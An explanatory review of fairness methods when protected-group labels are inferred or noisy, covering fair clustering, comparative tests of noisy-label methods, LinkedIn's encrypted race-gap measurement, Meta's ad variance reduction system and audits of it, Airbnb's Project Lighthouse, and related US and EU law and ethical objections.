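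Equalising the rates for guessed sex left a smaller true gap in this test. Bharti and colleagues reply that a developer without true labels couldn't know this, and could only see that the worst possible gap was larger. Whether the guarantee is worth a larger actual gap depends on how much harm an unexpectedly large gap would do. A modest labelled sample would often be more useful than either correction.

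### Expected numbers in clusters and shortlists

Clustering divides people or items into sets whose members are similar, and a fairness rule for it may limit the make-up of each set rather than a rate. For example, each cluster may have to contain between 40 and 60 per cent women. *Probabilistic Fair Clustering* (Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues, 2020) applies such limits when only each person's probability of being a woman is known. It adds up the probabilities in each cluster to get the expected number of women.

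The method first finds cluster centres with an ordinary algorithm that ignores groups. It then assigns people to these centres within the limits, minimising a measure of their distances from the centres. This step can split one person between clusters, so the method then rounds the result to put each person in a single cluster. With two groups, rounding changes the expected number in a cluster by at most one person. If the ordinary algorithm's distance measure is at most twice the minimum, that of the fair clusters is at most four times the minimum for clusters that meet the limits.

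The same method can limit the average age in each cluster. Rounding can then change a cluster's total age by up to the full range of ages. If ages span 60 years and a cluster has 20 people, its average could shift by about 3 years.

The real number of women can differ substantially from the expected number. If 20 people each have an independent probability of 0.5 of being a woman, the expected number is 10, but anything from 6 to 14 (30 to 70 per cent) would be unsurprising. For 2,000 such people, the share of women would almost certainly be between 47 and 53 per cent. The likely difference also depends on the individual probabilities. If ten people have a probability of 1 and ten have a probability of 0, the expected number is still 10, and the real number is exactly 10.

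The problem is serious for shortlists because they contain few people. If each of ten candidates has a 0.5 probability of being a woman, an employer expects five women, but there is about a one in six chance of three or fewer. Systematic errors make this worse, and they don't cancel out as the list grows. If the employer's criteria favour men over women with the same names, the name-based probabilities will, on average, overstate the number of women on the shortlist.

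For more than two groups, Esmaeili and colleagues assume that all clusters are large. They draw each person's group at random according to the probabilities, then run a fair clustering method as if the drawn groups were the true ones. They prove that the group counts are very likely to be close to their expected values, but the proof requires the errors to be independent.

In a test on 4,521 bank customers grouped by marital status, ordinary clustering missed the limits by up to 25 people, while the new method missed them by less than one and increased the clustering objective by no more than 2 per cent. Assigning everyone to their more likely group first also kept violations small, but it increased the objective more. If everyone has a probability slightly above 0.5 of belonging to the same group, this approach puts them all in that group, and no cluster can be balanced. The tests measured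 the expected number of people from each group, so they don't show how far the actual numbers were from the limits.

### Which methods held up in comparative tests?

In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) compared 14 methods on four datasets about public health insurance, employment, law school admissions and hospital readmissions. They flipped the recorded sex with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, repeated each test ten times, and measured fairness using people's true sex.

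Four methods did consistently well:

- sample reweighting, which gives more weight to under-represented combinations of sex and outcome
- exponentiated gradient reduction, which trains a model while adjusting penalties for unfairness
- the private-label method of Mozannar and colleagues
- adversarially reweighted learning, which uses no group data

Of these, only the private-label method was designed for noisy labels. Wang and colleagues' two methods had poor accuracy on all four datasets, and the fairness of the soft-assignment version was also inconsistent. In the Adult test of *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, soft assignment was 70 per cent accurate, worse than predicting a low income for everyone. Ghosh and colleagues left out the corrected-rate method because its software did not support their fairness measure.

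The success of the simpler methods is weaker evidence that they can handle noisy labels than it seems. When the flip probability is 0.5, the labels contain no information, so a method that is still fair must be fair for some other reason. One likely reason is that sample reweighting and exponentiated gradient reduction don't use sex when making decisions, whereas the ordinary models in the comparison did. Also, on the law school and hospital data, even ordinary models were roughly fair before any labels were flipped. Finally, the fairness measure averages the gaps for the two outcomes, so a gap in favour of women for one can cancel a gap in favour of men for the other.

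All these flips were random. The tests on Florida voters and chest X-rays are better evidence about systematic errors because their errors came from real names, addresses and images. Of the methods discussed here, Elzayn and colleagues' has the strongest experimental support for handling such errors, provided that a representative labelled sample is available.

Adversarially reweighted learning, which does not use group data, did about as well as methods that do on three of the four datasets. It trains a second network to find the kinds of people for whom the model makes the most errors, then gives them more weight. This helps a protected group only if its members are among the people the network finds. The method did not equalise error rates between men and women on the employment data, and its fairness varied from run to run on the insurance data. Another method without group data, which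 gives more weight to people with large errors, had poor accuracy on two datasets.

Ghosh and colleagues point out that an organisation can't tell in advance whether such a method will work on its own data. It needs reliable group labels to test the model before use, and again later in case the population changes.

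## How do organisations measure fairness without recording people's groups, and is that acceptable?

An organisation can measure gaps between groups without keeping a list of who belongs to which. One team holds the probabilities that people belong to each group, another holds the decisions, and software combines the two without showing either team the other's data. LinkedIn does this to check whether its AI systems treat US members of different races alike, as Osoba and colleagues described in June 2026.

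### What goes into LinkedIn's estimates

LinkedIn first tried to rely on its voluntary survey, which covers about 6 per cent of US members, with a statistical correction for differences between members who answer and those who don't. The corrected estimates were reliable for the direction of a gap but not for its size, and each AI system would have needed its own correction. LinkedIn now combines the survey answers with BISG probabilities, which are inferred from surname and postal code.

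Before combining them, it passes the survey answers through randomised response. With six racial categories and an ε of 4.5, the procedure keeps the true answer with probability

e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + 5) = 90/95 = 0.947

The procedure changes the other 5.26 per cent of answers, moving about 1 per cent to each wrong category. This flip rate is low, but it matters for small groups. Suppose 10,000 people answer and 100 of them are Native American. The procedure keeps about 95 of their labels and also labels about 104 other people as Native American, so more than half of the people labelled Native American are not.

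The privacy guarantee is also weak by itself, because a label can multiply the odds that someone belongs to one group rather than another by up to 90. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on several other protections.

One of these is clipping, which makes it harder to tell who answered the survey. An answer gives one category a probability of 1 and the others 0, which BISG rarely does, so without clipping anyone who saw the table could pick out who had answered. When a probability exceeds 0.825, LinkedIn lowers it by a small random amount and spreads the difference over the other categories. For 90 per cent of members, the highest BISG probability is below this limit. Like flipping, clipping tends to shrink the measured gaps slightly.

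### The encrypted calculation

The responsible AI team holds the race probabilities. The product team holds the data from the AI system under test, such as its scores and their outcomes. The calculation has six steps:

1. The responsible AI team encrypts its member IDs and race probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes the original table.
2. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time with its own key, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
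3. The product team encrypts its own member IDs and test values and sends them over.
4. The responsible AI team adds its own layer of encryption to those IDs. It matches the two tables on the doubly encrypted IDs, then deletes the IDs.
5. It decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have names or IDs attached, and uses them to calculate weighted sums of the test values, which stay encrypted.
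6. The product team decrypts the sums and calculates each group's result.

The matching in step 4 works because the two encryptions give the same result in either order. A toy version raises an ID to a secret power, which serves as the team's key, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose the ID is 5 and the teams' keys are 3 and 7. Applying 3 first gives 10, and then applying 7 gives 14. Applying 7 first gives 17, and then applying 3 also gives 14. Both teams' records for this member therefore get the same code without either team revealing its key.

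Step 5 uses additive homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known numbers, without decrypting them. This is enough to calculate a membership-weighted rate. The numerator, the sum of S × D, is calculated by multiplying each encrypted decision by a known probability and adding the results. The denominator is the sum of the matched people's probabilities.

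This kind of encryption doesn't allow division, so the responsible AI team calculates the numerator and denominator separately. It multiplies both by the same secret random number, and the product team divides them after decryption. For the four loan applicants with scores of 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, the weighted approvals were 1.8 and the total weight was 2.1. The encryption handles only whole numbers, so these are multiplied by 10 to become 18 and 21. If the secret number is 7, the product team sees 126 and 147 and divides them to get the correct rate of 0.857, without learning either original total.

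The system also cannot sort or compare encrypted numbers, so the product team does both before encrypting. The system estimates sampling error by repeating the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

According to Osoba and colleagues, the hardest part was testing the software, which cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system with one party.

### What LinkedIn measured

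LinkedIn has published results for two systems, the first of which ranks members. For each pair of neighbours in a ranked list, the fairness test subtracts the lower-ranked person's relevance from the higher-ranked person's, using relevance observed later. If members of one group often appear just below less relevant members of another, the average difference is negative. Each pair is weighted by the product of the two people's group-membership probabilities.

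Comparing six groups separately would have left too few pairs of some kinds, so LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared it with everyone else. It found no statistically significant evidence of unfair ranking in the top six positions.

The second system recommends items to members. LinkedIn compared the average quality of recommendations across all six groups. The confidence intervals for these averages overlapped, which LinkedIn counts as low bias. But every group's average was less than 80 per cent of the average for the system's full test data. An overall average can't be higher than all the group averages for the same people, so the people in the fairness test must have differed from those in the full set. Osoba and colleagues think this is probably because the test left out members outside the United States and residents of certain states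 with their own privacy laws.

Checking whether intervals overlap is also a lenient test. If two groups' averages are independent and each has a standard error of 1 percentage point, their 95 per cent intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 points, but a direct test of the difference would detect a gap of 2.8 points.

To validate the encrypted ranking test, the researchers created 40,000 artificial searches with known answers. The results were correct to within 0.0003, so the arithmetic works. But the researchers made race unrelated to the outcomes in these data, so the validation couldn't reveal the main error of a weighted estimate, which arises when people of different races with the same surname and postal code get different results.

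Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that BISG is not adjusted to LinkedIn's membership and that uninformative probabilities pull measured gaps towards zero. The confidence intervals don't account for errors in BISG, and they are calculated as if the races of people ranked next to each other were independent, which may be false if the system places similar people together. The finding of low bias is therefore weak evidence of parity between the true groups.

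The survey is only a limited check, because the people who answered it differ from other members. In one illustration, the weighted estimate was that 23.3 per cent of white members and 21.9 per cent of Black members held senior jobs. An earlier analysis of survey answers alone found a similar gap but much higher shares, at 34.6 and 33.4 per cent.

### Meta's system for housing advertisements

Meta uses inferred race both to measure what its advertising system does and to change it. In June 2022, the US government sued the company, alleging that its algorithms discriminated in deciding which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. According to the Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the settlement led Meta to develop the Variance Reduction System. Public Citizen reported that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

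For each advertisement, the system compares each group's share of the advertisement's views with that group's share of all advertising views among the people the advertiser targeted. It measures the difference as the smallest fraction of views that would have to move between groups to make the shares match. Meta calls this fraction "variance", though it is not the statistical variance. If men receive 40 per cent of an advertisement's views but 50 per cent of all advertising views among the targeted people, the variance is 10 per cent.

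Meta uses the gender that users state and infers their race from surname and postal code. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's ad system collects ad views in batches, counts them by estimated race and adds random noise to each count. A trained model then raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for a given user. The model receives a numerical summary of that user's activity and the direction of the current mismatch between the people eligible to see the ad and those who have seen it, but not the user's race or gender.

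This protects less than it may seem to. The model can correct a racial mismatch only if the summary helps to distinguish users of different races. The model therefore uses information related to race in individual auctions, even though it receives no record of anyone's race.

In a two-week test with real users, the share of housing advertisements with a mismatch above 10 per cent fell by 76 per cent for gender and 54 per cent for estimated race. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) then checked Meta's figures for May to August 2023 for the settlement. The table covers advertisements with at least 300 views.

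| Attribute | Allowed mismatch | Advertisements required to meet it | Advertisements that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 84.8% | 93.5% |
| Sex | 5% | 73.4% | 86.7% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 52.6% | 57.6% |

Guidehouse's recalculation matched Meta's figures exactly, but it started from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse did not have access to data on individuals, so it used artificial data to examine the effect of Meta's methods.

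In those data, 39.2 per cent of advertisements had a racial mismatch of at most 5 per cent. Meta's privacy noise lowered this figure to 36.6 per cent, while its practice of sampling the target audience raised it by 4.4 points to 43.6 per cent. That rise is nearly as large as the 5-point margin by which Meta passed this requirement. Many of the artificial advertisements were close to the limit, so the effect on real ones may be smaller. Guidehouse concluded that the sample size was reasonable.

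Meta also assigns a person to a racial group when their probability of belonging to it exceeds 50 per cent. The published figures therefore share the weaknesses of other thresholded estimates, and Guidehouse found that a cut-off of 60 per cent gave a different average mismatch.

### An audit from outside

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without access to Meta's internal data. They used North Carolina voter records, which include race, to build audiences with only Black people in some parts of the state and only white people in others. Meta reports where people saw an advertisement, so the researchers could work out the racial make-up of its viewers.

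The researchers ran pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing to switch on Meta's system. In all 18 tests by race, the mismatch was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. They didn't know Meta's target shares, so they used the average audience of the corrected advertisements as the target. This necessarily makes the corrected advertisements look better, but the resulting target of 42 per cent Black viewers was close to the 43 per cent in the audience that Meta had matched to real accounts.

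The system also reduced the number of people advertisements reached by 10 per cent on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12 per cent. In four of six comparisons for a hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less. The settlement permits this because it limits the difference between groups but does not protect the number of people reached.

As a simple alternative, the researchers split the budget equally between separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This reached more people in every group for the same money, but it requires the advertiser to know people's groups or Meta to infer them.

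Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where it worked less well. Without the system, 60 to 65 per cent of viewers of the hair-product advertisement were Black. The share was 43 to 44 per cent when the researchers labelled the advertisement as housing, but still 55 to 60 per cent when they labelled it as employment or credit. Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta’s Variance Reduction System* (2025) presents the audit to lawyers and enforcement agencies that may have to negotiate similar settlements.

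### Airbnb and the three designs compared

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures whether hosts accept guests of different races equally often. An outside organisation estimates the race a host would perceive from a guest's first name and profile photograph. Perceived race suits this purpose, and could be more relevant than the race a guest identifies with, because a host who discriminates acts on what they see.

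Airbnb protects the data with k-anonymity, which requires every record to match at least k − 1 others on the details that could identify someone. It also uses p-sensitivity, which requires each set of matching records to contain at least p different values of the sensitive attribute. Without p-sensitivity, a set whose members all had the same race would reveal that race. Unlike differential privacy, these rules don't limit what somebody with other information could learn.

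In 2022, Airbnb reported that guests perceived as Black had successfully booked 91.4 per cent of the time in 2021, compared with 94.1 per cent for guests perceived as white.

| | LinkedIn | Meta | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of race data | Surname, postal code and a voluntary survey | Surname and postal code | First name and photograph |
| Who combines the data | Two teams in the company | Meta | Airbnb, with an outside organisation |
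| Main privacy protection | Scrambled survey answers, clipping and encryption | Noise on counts of views | Minimum size and variety of each set of records |
| Use | Measurement | Measurement and changes to delivery | Measurement |
| Published result | No significant gap in two systems | A racial mismatch of at most 10% for 80.1% of housing advertisements | A 2.7-point gap between Black and white guests |

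Osoba and colleagues argue that LinkedIn's privacy guarantee is stronger than Meta's because the noise enters before anyone combines or analyses the data. This is true of the survey answers, but LinkedIn has only an inferred probability for most members, and randomised response doesn't apply to those probabilities. The strength of Meta's noise is hard to judge, because Imana and colleagues found that Meta had published neither its ε nor the size of its batches.

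### What the law allows

US law creates the problem that many of these systems are meant to solve. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by characteristics such as race, sex, age and marital status. But as Chen and colleagues explain, credit card companies and car lenders may ask applicants for their race only if answering is voluntary, and may use the answer only to check compliance. Mortgage lenders, however, must collect this information.

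Regulators therefore inferred race, although lenders may not use inferred race in their decisions. Regulators used the method to support their $98 million case against Ally, which bought loans from car dealers who could add to the interest rate. Critics objected that BISG seemed to overstate racial gaps, which thresholded estimates can do. In 2018, Congress cancelled the regulator's guidance on this kind of car lending, but credit discrimination remained illegal.

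A more basic change concerns disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. Such a claim usually starts with a gap in approval rates. In April 2025, an executive order made these cases a low priority for federal agencies, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its credit rules. If only intentional discrimination is unlawful, a measured gap is at most indirect evidence, and lenders have less legal reason to look for one.

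Federal enforcement policy doesn't settle the matter everywhere. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and private parties can sue under it. Some states have also moved towards more testing. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that discriminate unfairly. A 2023 draft regulation would require life insurers to infer applicants' race from names and addresses, and to investigate further if approval rates differed by 5 percentage points or more. In 2024, New York's financial regulator told insurers to assess their AI systems for unfair discrimination.

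The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation, with some exceptions. Organisations cannot avoid the prohibition by inferring these attributes, because the EU's highest court held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal them have the same protection. The prohibition does not cover sex or age.

Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process these sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the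 organisations that use them.

LinkedIn's practice of deleting data after each measurement fits these conditions well. Airbnb's use of an outside organisation might fit less easily. The US surname lists and racial categories would not transfer to the EU. Osoba and colleagues note that migration status, religion and Roma descent matter to different degrees in different EU countries, which often lack comparable records.

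### Objections to inferring race or gender

One objection is that the inference can be wrong. A person may find it degrading to be assigned the wrong race or gender. Errors are also more common for some people, such as women who have taken a husband's surname. A system that guesses gender as male or female is wrong about every non-binary person.

Even a correct inference uses categories that somebody else chose. Under the US standard that LinkedIn follows, people of Middle Eastern descent have no category of their own. The federal government added one in 2024, and its agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. Until a company adopts the new category, it cannot detect a gap that affects this group.

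Consent is a further problem. Someone who declines to state their race on a survey may not want the company to infer it from their name. Once the data exist, the company or a government may also use them for other purposes, such as targeting the people they describe. Osoba and colleagues point out that these harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is supposed to protect.

The main reply is that a company can't correct disparities it hasn't measured, and that refusing to collect data doesn't remove them. The racial gap in US tax audits, for example, came to light only because researchers inferred taxpayers' race. People suffer discrimination because of racial categories even though those categories are social conventions.

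This reply justifies statistics about groups, which don't require a decision about any individual. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* makes a similar distinction in its title. LinkedIn's rule against assigning anyone to a single race follows the same principle, while Meta's 50 per cent cut-off does not.

Using group probabilities without storing them answers some of these objections better than others. It largely removes the insult of a wrong label, since no employee sees the label and no record of it remains. But errors in the probabilities still affect the totals. If they hide a real gap between groups, the company may wrongly conclude that its system is fair, harming the members of the disadvantaged group.

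Deletion also reduces the risk of leaks and reuse, but the company can make the same inference again, because it still has everyone's surname and postal code and the census tables are public. Imana and colleagues make this point about Meta's noise, asking why an estimate that anyone could reproduce needs such protection. At LinkedIn, both teams work for the same company, so the encryption protects against a careless employee or a stolen file more than against a decision by management. Rules on who may run a measurement, and for what purpose, therefore matter at least as much as the encryption.

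The same protections make outside checks harder. Guidehouse had no individual records to examine, and an auditor who arrived after LinkedIn had deleted its data would have none either. A company could partly make up for this by letting an auditor run the system on test data with known gaps between groups, including gaps among people with the same surname and postal code.

Using temporary probabilities doesn't resolve the objection about categories, because a company that spreads probability over six groups still assumes that those are the right six. It also doesn't mean that people have consented. A company could tell people about the estimates and let them opt out, but the people who remained would again be a self-selected sample.
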